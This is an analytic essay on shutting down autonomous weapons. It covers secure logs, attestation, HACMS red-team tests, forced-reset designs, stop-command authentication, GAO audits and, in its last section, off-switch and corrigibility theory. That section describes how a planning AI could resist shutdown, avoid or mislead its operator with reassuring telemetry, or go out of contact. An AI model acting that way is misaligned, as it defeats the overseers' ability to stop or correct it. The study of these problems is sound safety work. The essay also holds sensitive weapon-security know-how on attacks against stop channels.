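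Someone can also cut off the end of a log. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 could delete everything after entry 399, and the remaining chain would pass every check. On a crashed drone, the early ending might look like the moment of impact. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest digest at intervals or stores it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history could disappear without immediate detection. At ten entries a second and one stored digest every ten seconds, up to 100 entries could be lost. If a jammer blocks the link for 20 minutes, that number rises to 12,000. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems store a digest after every privileged action, which for a weapon would mean after every attack, but a jammed weapon cannot send the digest to the separate service.

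It also matters who holds the outside copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* criticises Amazon's log service because users have to trust Amazon, which does not work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The same problem arises after a disputed strike if the army keeps the weapon, the log and the only copy of the last digest, because it could replace all three with versions that match. Lodging the digests with a military prosecutor's office or an ally would make this harder, and the recipient could learn almost nothing about the operation from the digests alone.

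### Remote attestation

A log is only as trustworthy as the software that feeds it. Remote attestation lets a verifier, such as a ground station, check that software from a distance by having the device send a signed report on what it is running. The verifier first sends the device a random number. The device's root of trust, a small part assumed to be sound, calculates a keyed digest over the program memory and that number. The verifier then compares the result with the value it expects from approved software. Because the number is new each time, an old report from before a break-in will not match.

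*Privaros* (2020) applied remote attestation to a delivery drone. A protected part of the processor held the drone's private key, measured the software as it started, and produced a report of those measurements and the applications that ran. A building's owner could use the report to check that the drone was running approved privacy software before letting it in.

Attestation confirms that the software is the approved version, but not that it works well. A targeting model with a serious flaw passes attestation as long as its file is unchanged. A check of stored programs can also miss an intruder who makes unmodified code run in the wrong order.

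### The gap between checking and acting

An attestation report describes the device at the moment of the check. Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025) point out in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* that malware might arrive after one check and remove itself before the next, leaving both reports clean. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, measured how this gap affects a physical decision. In their experiment, an emergency vehicle requests a green signal from a traffic light, and a roadside computer has to decide in time. A driving simulator supplied the speed and distance, but the computer and its security chip were real. The computer refreshed the evidence about its own software every two seconds. In the worst case, the request came just before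 a refresh, when the evidence was two seconds old.

The decision took 0.42 seconds in the median run and at most 0.56 seconds in 95 per cent of runs. The team accepted the evidence only if its age at the decision was no more than the time the vehicle had needed, when it asked, to reach the junction. The vehicle therefore had to ask from at least this distance:

distance = speed × (0.56 s + age of the evidence at the request)

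At 110 kilometres per hour, the distance travelled is 17 metres with new evidence, 78 metres with evidence two seconds old and 323 metres with evidence ten seconds old. Of the 60 combinations of distance, speed and timing tested, 46 met the conditions with a two-second refresh and 24 with a ten-second refresh, the longest gap the system tolerated. A simulation that ignored security delays would have accepted all 60.

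Heavy network traffic raised the average decision time by 27 per cent. The result comes from only seven trials, which are enough to suggest that traffic slows decisions but too few to measure by how much.

The same delays would matter more for a fast weapon. If a drone flying at 50 metres per second was last checked two seconds before its request, it would cover 128 metres between that check and the decision. If the check was ten seconds before the request, it would cover 528 metres. Checking more often shrinks the gap without new hardware. The weapon could instead request a new check for each attack, but it would then have to wait for the answer, and it would need a working link if the verifier is on the ground.

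A reliable verdict is also useless if the weapon can operate regardless of it. In the traffic experiment, the software under examination, the verifier and the decision program all ran on one computer. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controlled that computer could suppress an unfavorable verdict before it took effect. They suggest moving the verifier to another machine or having the traffic light's controller obtain the verdict independently. On a weapon, the equivalent would be a separate circuit that keeps the fuze safe until it receives a recent, valid report. The weapon would then be unable to fire if its targeting software did not cooperate.

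### Checking a whole swarm

Checking a swarm one drone at a time can also miss a compromised drone. Drone A may pass at 10:00 and an intruder may take it over a second later, before drone B passes at 10:01. The ground station would then wrongly list both as sound.

Frolikov and colleagues tried to close this gap by having every device run its check at the same moment, using a clock or a timer. Small additions to the processor ensure that the check starts on time even if malicious software controls the rest of the device. The check is also much shorter than usual because special hardware records when the program memory last changed, and the device reports only that record instead of hashing the whole memory. On a processor running at 8 megahertz, the request and report together took about 43 milliseconds. Hashing just 4 kilobytes of memory on a similar processor takes about 450 milliseconds.

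| Scheme | Processor speed | Time for a device to prepare its report |
|---|---|---|
| Frolikov and colleagues (2025) | 8 MHz | About 30 ms |
| DIAT (2019), which also checks the order in which code runs | 168 MHz | 835 ms |
| SANA (2016) | 48 MHz | About 3.1 s |
| SEDA (2015), coordinating device | 8 MHz | At least 56.9 s |
| SEDA (2015), coordinating device, different security hardware | 24 MHz | At least 0.35 s |

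The figures come from the comparison by Frolikov and colleagues. The results depend heavily on the hardware, as the two rows for SEDA show, so the ranking is only a rough guide. DIAT is the most relevant to drones, because its developers built it on the PX4 autopilot. A delay of 835 milliseconds would be tolerable before launch but awkward before each attack, since a drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover 42 metres in that time.

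In simulations with up to a million devices, the time the new scheme took grew slowly when messages spread through a branching network, and stayed at 343 milliseconds when every device was in direct contact with the verifier. The physical prototype was three circuit boards wired to a laptop. The design assumes that a path to every device always exists, that the paths do not change during the check, and that nobody jams the network or opens a device. In combat, all of these assumptions could fail within a minute. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) also lists unreliable links and managing large numbers of keys as difficulties for small civil drones. Some schemes allow for movement, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) considers one of them, PADS, suitable for swarms whose members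 keep changing position.

*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the interval between a successful software check and the device's first use. The scheme sets up a new communication key during the check. The key requires a secret, which a security chip in each device releases only if its measurements of the software match the approved values. A commander could similarly renew expiring authorisations only for drones that passed the check.

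Physical capture needs a different defence, because an enemy who extracts a drone's key could answer every check correctly from a laptop. Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which neighbouring devices exchange heartbeats and report any that fall silent, on the assumption that taking a device apart takes time. An hour of silence from a factory sensor is a good reason for suspicion, but silence is a much weaker sign of capture in war, where drones also fall silent when they lose their links. A cautious commander could revoke the key of every drone that had been silent long enough to be opened, but would lose some uncompromised drones.

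### Evidence against secrecy

The logs most useful to investigators are also valuable to whoever captures the machine. Stored routes can lead back to the launch site, and target candidates with their confidence scores reveal which disguises work. The unencrypted computers recovered at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine illustrate this risk. But a force that keeps no logs to avoid it will be unable to explain its own accidents.

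A drone can keep logs without exposing most of them to a captor if its recorder encrypts them so that only an outside key can decrypt them. The recorder carries only a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, and the matching private key stays at a headquarters. The recorder encrypts each block of entries with a fresh random key, encrypts that key with the public key, and then erases the unencrypted copy of the random key. A captor who reads every chip in the drone gets at most the block that the recorder was still writing. The drone's own software cannot read the old entries either.

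*AuthGuard-R* proposes encrypting only the sensitive fields, such as locations, and keeping no more data than an investigation needs. Leaving the other fields unencrypted makes routine maintenance easier, because a mechanic can read the battery data without access to the target data, but it also gives a captor more to study. Even with full encryption, the number and size of log entries may reveal when the weapon was busy, unless the recorder writes blocks of equal size at regular intervals.

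Digests sent before the weapon is lost let investigators confirm later that a recovered log is genuine. A 32-byte digest takes about 27 milliseconds to send at 9,600 bits per second, so it can travel with the ordinary telemetry and adds little to the risk that an enemy locates the transmitter. But a digest cannot restore the entries if the warhead destroys the log, so a munition would have to transmit the essential contents before impact, such as the last camera frame, the chosen target, the software version and the latest state of the stop control. Another drone could store them if the ground station was out of reach.

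A history tree also lets investigators publish part of a log without exposing the rest, by releasing one entry along with its 20 digests. Short, predictable entries need extra protection, because an outsider could hash both "stop order received" and "no stop order" and see which one matches a published digest. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. *NovaFabric* includes proofs that cover deletions, so a reader can verify the remaining record after someone has removed private data.

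None of this forces the holder of the private key to use it. If a drone hits a hospital and local investigators recover its recorder, they will have an authentic log that only the attacking army can open. Splitting the key among several holders would prevent one office from blocking an inquiry, but if all of them belong to the same government, that government can still block it. Giving a share to an ally or an international body would make refusal harder, but would also give one more organisation a secret that an enemy might steal.

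## Security experiments on links, onboard computers and forced resets

Range qualification tests expose a stop control to heat, shock and radio noise, but not to people trying to defeat it. The most useful public experiment with such attackers was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a "red team" of professional attackers then tried to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the aircraft tests in detail. DARPA employed two of its three authors, so the account comes from inside the programme.

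### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The red team had six weeks in each round and could read the source code and design documents, but it had no physical access to the aircraft. DARPA excluded physical attacks because remote attacks are easier to repeat against many vehicles at once, and it assumed the hardware worked correctly. The results therefore give little guidance about a drone that an enemy has captured and opened.

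| Stage | Attacker's access | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Remote, with full knowledge of the design | None beyond the original quadcopter software | Control of the quadcopter in flight, with its operator shut out |
| Phase 1 | The same | Rewritten quadcopter software | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights over one part of the onboard computer | A verified barrier around the flight-critical software | Loss of an unprotected camera program, with no effect on flight |
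| Phase 3 | Malware from a maintenance worker or inside a camera module | A verified geofence on a helicopter | The helicopter stayed in its zone |

For the first phase, researchers replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved mathematically that the aircraft drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication, and that every valid message that reaches it will eventually affect the motors. A commanded stop needs a guarantee very close to the second one, because it rules out software that receives a genuine order and then loses it. However, the proof sets no time limit for the order to take effect, and it doesn't cover orders that jamming prevents from reaching the aircraft.

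In the second phase, the researchers deliberately added an unsecured camera application. It ran on Linux, a large general-purpose operating system, on the same computer as the software that handled messages from the ground. DARPA gave the red team administrator rights over the Linux side, so the attackers started with access inside the aircraft and could run any code they liked within Linux. They destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not break out of Linux, and the quadcopter flew on normally. They also failed to break out on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

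This test is the closest match to an autonomous weapon. Targeting software, like the camera application, is too large for anyone to prove correct, but a designer could confine it to one part of the computer and keep the stop control in another.

In the third phase, researchers tested an independent monitor under attack. They gave the Little Bird helicopter a geofence, a program that overrides the others to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and neither source of malware could make it leave. This is direct evidence that an onboard limit can hold against hostile code elsewhere in the vehicle, although the test covered only two routes of attack.

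The guarantees also don't cover what a message means. Amorim and colleagues point out that the rewritten autopilot would still obey a harmful command if it was authentic and correctly formed. They add that few people have adopted the autopilot. The tools used to build it have spread further, and DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry now use them. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* project page describes similar work on ground vehicles, including a self-driving heavy transporter.

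### What the seL4 proofs cover

The barrier inside the onboard computer was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which memory and devices. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of machine-checked proof.

The main proof shows that seL4's code always behaves as its specification requires. Others show that a program cannot gain more access than the system's designers granted, and that designers can configure seL4 so that partitions do not influence each other. Another covers the translation into machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result.

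How well seL4 protects a stop control depends heavily on the permissions that designers grant. If they let the targeting software write to the stop control's settings, seL4 will correctly allow it. If the stop control takes its position data from the targeting side, hostile software there can send it a false position without breaking the isolation between them.

The proofs also assume that the hardware and the start-up code work properly. A camera or radio chip that can write directly to memory could bypass the kernel, so designers have to restrict that access in hardware. A proof about access also does not guarantee that a stop program will run in time. Even if no attacker can alter the program, it still needs its turn on the processor before the drone reaches a town. HACMS researchers added real-time extensions to the kernel in the last phase.

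Assumptions like these do fail. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers for the C programming language, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent testing the proven part found no wrong code. Assessors of a "formally verified" stop control should therefore look first at the parts outside the proof.

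### Resetting a device whose software is hostile

A barrier between programs doesn't help once an intruder controls the whole computer. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) address that situation in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* with CIDER, a system designed to recover large numbers of sensors, traffic lights and similar devices without sending a technician to each. The researchers call the goal "dominance", meaning that a central server can force a device to run any chosen program within a limited time.

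CIDER is a dead-man control that resets a device using a small separate timer wired to the device's reset pin. Software can start the timer but cannot stop it, and only a message signed by the server can postpone the reset.

Suppose an intruder takes over a traffic light that has four hours left on its timer. When the device last started, a short trusted program ran before anything else. It checked that the server had approved the main software, then locked its own code and secret key and started the timer. The locks are hardware latches, which software can close but only a reset can open. The intruder therefore controls everything that runs now, but cannot change what will run first after the next reset.

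To postpone that reset, the device must get a fresh random number from the timer and send it to the server with a remote attestation report. If the server accepts the report, it signs a ticket containing the number and the extra time. The timer checks both the signature and the number, so the device can't reuse an old ticket.

Once the administrators notice the break-in, they tell the server to refuse. Within four hours, the timer resets the device. The trusted program runs again, finds no permission to start the main software, and calls a recovery program that downloads a repaired version. After another reset, the trusted program installs the repair and starts it.

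A device can also get permission for its next start in advance, so that it does not have to contact the server at every start. But the old, vulnerable software may then start once more after the server has stopped authorizing it. Xu and colleagues suggest shorter timer periods to compensate.

They built CIDER on three commercial boards and measured the delay in seconds before the main software could start:

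| Board | Without CIDER | Permission already stored | Permission fetched from the server | Repair downloaded and installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge (about $240) | 0.98 | 1.25 | 6.42 | 15.6 |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 (about $35) | 1.25 | 1.73 | 8.61 | 20.8 |
| Nucleo-L476RG (about $15) | 0.01 | 4.35 | 17.5 | 30.2 |

The repair in the last column was only 4 kilobytes, so a realistic one would take longer. During normal operation, benchmark programs slowed by an average of only 0.28 to 0.64 per cent, even when the devices fetched a new ticket every minute. Fetching a ticket took about 0.6 seconds on average, with wide variation. The processor in the prototype timer costs less than $3 in bulk.

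These measurements show that CIDER adds little overhead and works with ordinary software. They are weaker evidence of security than the HACMS tests, because the evaluation measured compatibility and speed and did not include a red team. The design assumes that the server is secure and that attackers have no physical access to the device, and it works only if someone notices the break-in.

### Why a reset in flight is harder

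An air-quality sensor loses a few readings when it restarts, but a quadcopter starts to fall when the computer controlling its motors resets. From 100 metres, it would reach the ground in about 4.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance, while the fastest board in the table takes 15.6 seconds to install a repair. An aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second would travel 780 metres unsteered in those 15.6 seconds.

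In CIDER, software can see when the reset is due. Cooperative software can use this to prepare, for example by putting its surroundings in a safe condition, but hostile software can use it to make sure the reset comes at the worst moment.

The two-computer layout from the second phase of HACMS could allow a forced reset in flight without loss of control. One computer kept the quadcopter stable while the other handled communications and the flight plan. A timer could reset only the second computer while the first held the aircraft level or flew a preset circle. The stabilising computer would then need very strong protection, because nobody could safely reset it in the air. On a weapon, the reset line should also disarm the fuze, so that the warhead is not live when the software restarts.

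CIDER can also start a simple "safe mode" program from protected storage when the server is out of reach. Xu and colleagues give the example of a lift that keeps running with its network connection off. For a drone, the equivalent might be a program that can only fly the aircraft to a chosen field and land it.

Jamming is the larger problem. Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot block communication indefinitely, and cite a 2015 finding that fewer than 1% of network-flooding attacks lasted more than 24 hours. An army can run a jammer for weeks, so it could force false stops in CIDER, as in any other dead-man control.

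Later designs try to eliminate the separate timer or the full reset. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* re-examines CIDER and its successor, Lazarus, which moved the timer into TrustZone, a protected area of many ARM processors. This removes a component but puts the timer on the same chip as the software it is supposed to control.

In 2022 Esmerald Aliaj, Ivan De Oliveira Nunes and Gene Tsudik proposed GAROTA, an "active" root of trust for very small processors. An ordinary root of trust can prove whether an action happened, but malware can prevent the action by ignoring the request. GAROTA's hardware guarantees that a chosen trusted routine runs when a set event occurs, such as a timer expiring or a message arriving, even if malware controls the rest of the device. For a stop control, that routine could cut the motor or lock the fuze without a restart.

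Another 2022 design, RT-TEE by Jinwen Wang and colleagues, addresses the timing problem. It uses TrustZone to reserve processor time and access to sensors and motors for critical tasks, so hostile software cannot take these away. The team tested it in simulation and on a real quadcopter. The design suits an aircraft better than a reset does because the trusted flight controller can keep running while the rest of the software is hostile.

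### Intruders and software that plans

In all these experiments, the threat was a human attacker or code that an attacker had planted. The barriers should also work against an AI system that tries to avoid being stopped, since a latch or a reset pin works the same way whatever the software's purpose. Testing against an attacker with administrator rights is a fairly demanding substitute for testing against such a system, provided the system has no way in that the red team missed.

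The rest of CIDER transfers less well. The server renews tickets for approved software, but that software may include a targeting model with a harmful goal. The model would keep passing attestation, so the timer would never run out. A forced reset wouldn't solve the problem either, because the trusted start-up program would load the same model again.

A system that plans could also leave the barriers alone and use its permitted channels. For example, it might send reassuring telemetry so that nobody orders a stop. The HACMS red team tried to disrupt the aircraft, so its failure to do so is not evidence about an opponent whose best strategy is to look normal.

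### Authenticating the stop command

An enemy who can send a stop command that weapons obey can disable them without shooting them down. The stop channel is an especially attractive target because it has priority over everything else on board, and one false command might disable a whole fleet.

The standard defence is to attach a short code to every command, calculated from its contents and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. The length of the code determines how well it resists guessing. If an enemy can make ten independent guesses a second for an hour, the chance that at least one succeeds is about:

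1 − e^(−36,000 / 2ᵇ)

Here *b* is the number of bits in the code. In an hour-long attempt, the enemy succeeds about 42 per cent of the time against a 16-bit code, about once in 120,000 attempts against a 32-bit code, and practically never against a 64-bit code. A 64-bit code takes 7 milliseconds to send at 9,600 bits per second, so there is little reason to use a shorter one.

A digital signature is longer. The type CIDER uses has 512 bits, which take 53 milliseconds to send at the same speed. But a captured weapon then holds only the public key, which the captor cannot use to forge orders.

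Neither method prevents a replay, in which an enemy records a genuine stop order on Monday and sends it again on Tuesday. There are several ways to make each command valid only once:

| Method | How the receiver rejects an old command | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | It accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted | It must remember that number through a power cut |
| Time stamp | It accepts only commands from the last few seconds | Both ends need accurate clocks |
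| Random challenge | It sends out a new random number, which the command must include | The weapon has to transmit, and the exchange takes time |

CIDER uses random challenges, which suit a ticket that a device can request hours in advance. They work poorly for an urgent stop, because a drone that cannot transmit could not send the challenge that a valid stop order must answer. Numbering orders with a counter works over a one-way link, but an enemy could block a genuine order and deliver it later, and the receiver would accept it because it had never seen that number. Adding a generous expiry time limits how long an enemy can delay an order, without requiring a very accurate clock.

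Authentication can also cause a genuine stop command to fail. The HACMS quadcopter drops every message without valid authentication, including any its rightful operator sends with the wrong key. If one crew in 200 took off with a mismatched key, five in every 1,000 stops would fail for that reason alone, five times the total that American test ranges allow for a termination system. A preflight check in which the receiver verifies a test command without acting on it would find most of these errors.

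Fisher and colleagues suspect that the maker of the original quadcopter cared more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out. That choice is defensible for a hobby drone, but an armed drone can kill people if its operator loses control or a stranger takes it.

If a missile destroys the only copy of the key for a commanded stop, nobody can order the weapon to stop. If the lost key renews a dead-man control, every weapon that depends on it stops. CIDER has the second weakness because its devices accept a new key from the server only if the old key has signed the change. Without the old key, no device could receive another ticket, and technicians would presumably have to visit them all.

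A spare copy of the key at another headquarters reduces this risk, but gives the enemy a second place to steal it from. Designers can limit the damage from a theft by using a separate key that authorises only stops, so that a thief could cause false stops but not steer the weapons or fire them. Replacing a stolen key during a mission is also awkward, because a weapon that misses the change will ignore stop orders signed with the new key and obey the enemy's orders signed with the old one.

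### Audits of American weapons

HACMS tested unusually well-protected aircraft. American weapons were usually much less secure, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews the Pentagon's 2012–2017 tests of weapons in the later stages of development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had weaknesses that could have compromised their missions.

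In one case, two testers gained access to a weapon in an hour and full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens in real time. For a stop control, a compromised terminal is worse than a lost radio link, because operators send genuine stop orders from the terminal.

Operators often failed to notice the testers' attacks. One test team worked for several weeks without detection. Another rebooted a system, which left it briefly unable to carry out its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. An enemy who can trigger false stops may therefore escape blame if the weapon is already unreliable. Several systems had logged the testers' activity, but the operators never read the logs, so making them tamper-resistant would not have helped.

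Programmes did not always fix the weaknesses that testers found. One programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones again. Fixes can also be slow for good reason. Officials from one programme were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months. GAO notes that shutting down and rebooting, a common response to a computer intrusion, is problematic for an aircraft.

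These findings are more than eight years old and cover weapons in general, and GAO does not report how stop controls performed. The tests probably understated the problem at the time, since most lasted from a few days to a few weeks and one team had only 41 hours. Testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and could not attack some contractors' networks. Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations replied that a real enemy would not face testers' limits on time and money.

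GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that the department was testing earlier and more often, but that three of the five programmes examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so the weapon may lack a secure stop channel if the contract doesn't require one. GAO recommended that the services issue guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials told GAO that they expected to finish their guidance, which would also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

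The Pentagon has cut the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees these tests, under a May 2025 order. GAO (2026) found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, the office's director also decides what data the Pentagon collects after a system's first operational tests, so the cuts may also reduce the evidence on whether deactivation works in service.

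## Whether a system would interfere with its own off-switch

The attackers in HACMS and in the Pentagon's tests were people. An autonomous weapon's own software may also have an incentive to interfere with a shutdown, if shutting down would keep it from reaching its goal.

A fixed-rule autopilot has no incentive to interfere with its off-switch. It compares the aircraft's heading with the planned one and moves the rudder, and no step in its program calculates the effects of a shutdown. A bug or a stuck relay can keep it running, but it doesn't search for ways to avoid being shut down. Only systems that plan ahead or learn their behaviour from rewards could have such an incentive.

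Some systems that plan would not interfere with their own off-switch either. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans its moves but has no information about people who could shut it down and no means of preventing them. A weapon's designers therefore need to know whether the planning software takes account of the stop control, and whether its actions can affect that control.

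### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot moves first. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off-switch. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure how good the action would be for them.

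Suppose the robot assigns an 80 per cent probability to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 20 per cent probability to it being worth −20. These numbers and the extensions below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 8 |

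Waiting is best because the person lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a person who always judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

Here *U* is the action's value to the person. The first quantity is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example they are 8 and 4, so waiting is worth 4 more than acting. The advantage of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the person. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off-switch working even without a rule requiring it.

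The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

The payoff from waiting drops below 4 once *e* exceeds one third, so the robot does better by bypassing the person. A commander who approves every proposal without reading it also gives the robot no reason to preserve the switch, because waiting for that commander yields exactly 4, the same as acting at once.

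When a robot is more confident, much less human error is enough to make waiting worse than acting. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is worse once the person errs more than about one time in 50. A completely certain robot has a reason to bypass anyone who might wrongly overrule it. Overconfident targeting software would pick wrong targets and would also have more reason to bypass its operator.

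A bad radio link has a similar effect. Suppose the link is down with probability *j*, and silence means off, as it does with a dead-man control. Waiting for a perfect judge then yields 8(1 − j), which falls below 4 once *j* exceeds one half. If the person also makes mistakes, the robot tolerates fewer lost links:

| Chance that the person errs | Chance of a lost link above which waiting loses |
|---|---|
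| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 9% |

If silence meant "go ahead" instead, waiting for a perfect judge would yield 8 − 4j, which never falls below 4. The robot would have no reason to bypass the person, but a jammer could prevent the person from stopping it. A designer who wants silence to mean off therefore can't rely on the robot's incentives to protect the dead-man control in a heavily jammed area, and has to put the timer where the software can't reach it.

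Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated human error differently. They assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

The person allows the action with probability π, and π′ measures how fast that probability rises with the action's value. P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is much more likely to allow actions of higher value. The second is what the robot would lose if the off-switch were triggered at random. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge.

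*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error, which it calls typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its reason to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the facts warrant makes it less useful. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their game has only one decision, and the robot can learn about the goal only from the person. If it could learn about the goal in another way, it might gain by disabling the switch first and deciding for itself later. An autonomous weapon's sensors may keep gathering information throughout its flight, so its reason to wait may be weaker than the robot's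 in the game.

### When the goal itself contains an error

The robot in the off-switch game waits because its program allows for being wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the mistake may lie in a part of the program that the robot never questions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does.)

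In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system calculates the harmful outcome as +54. It can still learn from an order to stop which case is more likely, but it rates both cases above stopping, so it carries on. A faulty system therefore takes the harmful action 5 per cent of the time, and the loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. The system can never gain the person more than 2, so the person loses on average.

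| Design | Average result for the person |
|---|---|
| No off-switch | Loss |
| Off-switch, but the system decides whether to obey | Loss |
| System always obeys a stop order | Gain of 0.9 |
| System always obeys, but can avoid situations where an order can reach it | Loss |
| Large reward to the system for stopping | 0, because sound systems stop as well |

The objection depends on an error that no order can correct. Carey chose the probabilities to show that the failure is possible, not to estimate how often programmers make such mistakes. *Human Control* (2023) notes that CIRL systems may also ignore instructions if they start from inaccurate beliefs or deal with a less rational person.

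The objection is serious for stop controls because people need them most when everything else has gone wrong. Carey prefers a system that will shut down even if its goals and beliefs contain errors, provided one small, verified module works. An independent monitor and a hardware-forced reset both follow this approach.

Obeying stop commands is still not enough, as the fourth row of the table shows. A drone with only a commanded stop could do the equivalent by flying out of radio range. A planner that gains from staying switched on would also gain from being out of contact. If the planner can't alter the timer, a dead-man control reverses this incentive, because losing contact triggers the stop.

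### Compensating a system for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different approach, utility indifference, in 2010. The designers make shutting down worth as much to the system as the expected value of carrying on. If carrying on with the mission has an expected value of 8, being shut down is also worth 8, so the system gains nothing by resisting.

Nate Soares and colleagues examined the idea in a 2015 paper on what they called "corrigible" systems. According to the definition quoted in *Human Control*, such a system tolerates or assists people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserves people's control over any new subsystems it creates.

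Utility indifference falls well short of that definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 result as making the robot, at best, indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off. If the stop receiver on a drone failed in flight, an indifferent system would have no reason to report the fault or turn back.

Carey shows that a slight change in incentives can upset the balance. In one version, the system gets its compensation only if it reaches a point where someone can stop it. It goes there and accepts the shutdown if avoiding that point would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the point if doing so brings even a small benefit, which could be just finding another use for the off-switch's computing power. For the same reason, the system might build subsystems without an off-switch, which would matter for a large drone that launches smaller ones.

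If designers continuously adjusted the compensation to keep the system exactly indifferent, the system would have no basis for choosing between the options. If it asked a person to break every tie, it would need a human decision whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat much of the purpose of autonomy. Too much compensation would make the system try to get itself switched off. Utility indifference therefore works only if the designers calculate the compensation exactly and nothing else gives the system a reason to prefer one option.

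### Learning without learning to avoid the operator

A system can also learn to avoid shutdown during training. Suppose a drone scores 10 for patrolling a northern route and 7 for a southern one, but an operator calls it home on half of its northern flights, which then score 0. If the software averages the scores for each route, it rates the northern route at 5 and switches to the southern one. It has learned to avoid the operator, even though it contains no representation of an operator.

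Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with "safely interruptible" agents. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as forcing the agent to change its behaviour. If there are some limits on how often interruptions occur, "off-policy" learning methods still find the behaviour that would have been best without them. One such method, Q-learning, rates each step by the best continuation available, whatever the agent did next. In the example, it would still rate the northern route at 10 because the drone could have completed the patrol if the operator had not called it home.

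This result assumes that the system gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn from, and that the interruptions do not change the rewards it is learning about. It also takes the goal as given, so if the goal contains Carey's sign error, safe interruptibility helps the system learn to pursue the wrong goal. The method also gives the system no reason to keep its switch working. For a munition whose software doesn't change after launch, the method matters only in training, when engineers may stop thousands of simulated flights.

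### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley examines how general the problem is, with theorems that cover a wider class of systems than the 2015 work by Soares and colleagues. He uses "prefers" to describe a pattern of behaviour and does not claim that the system has feelings. In his basic setting, the system can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

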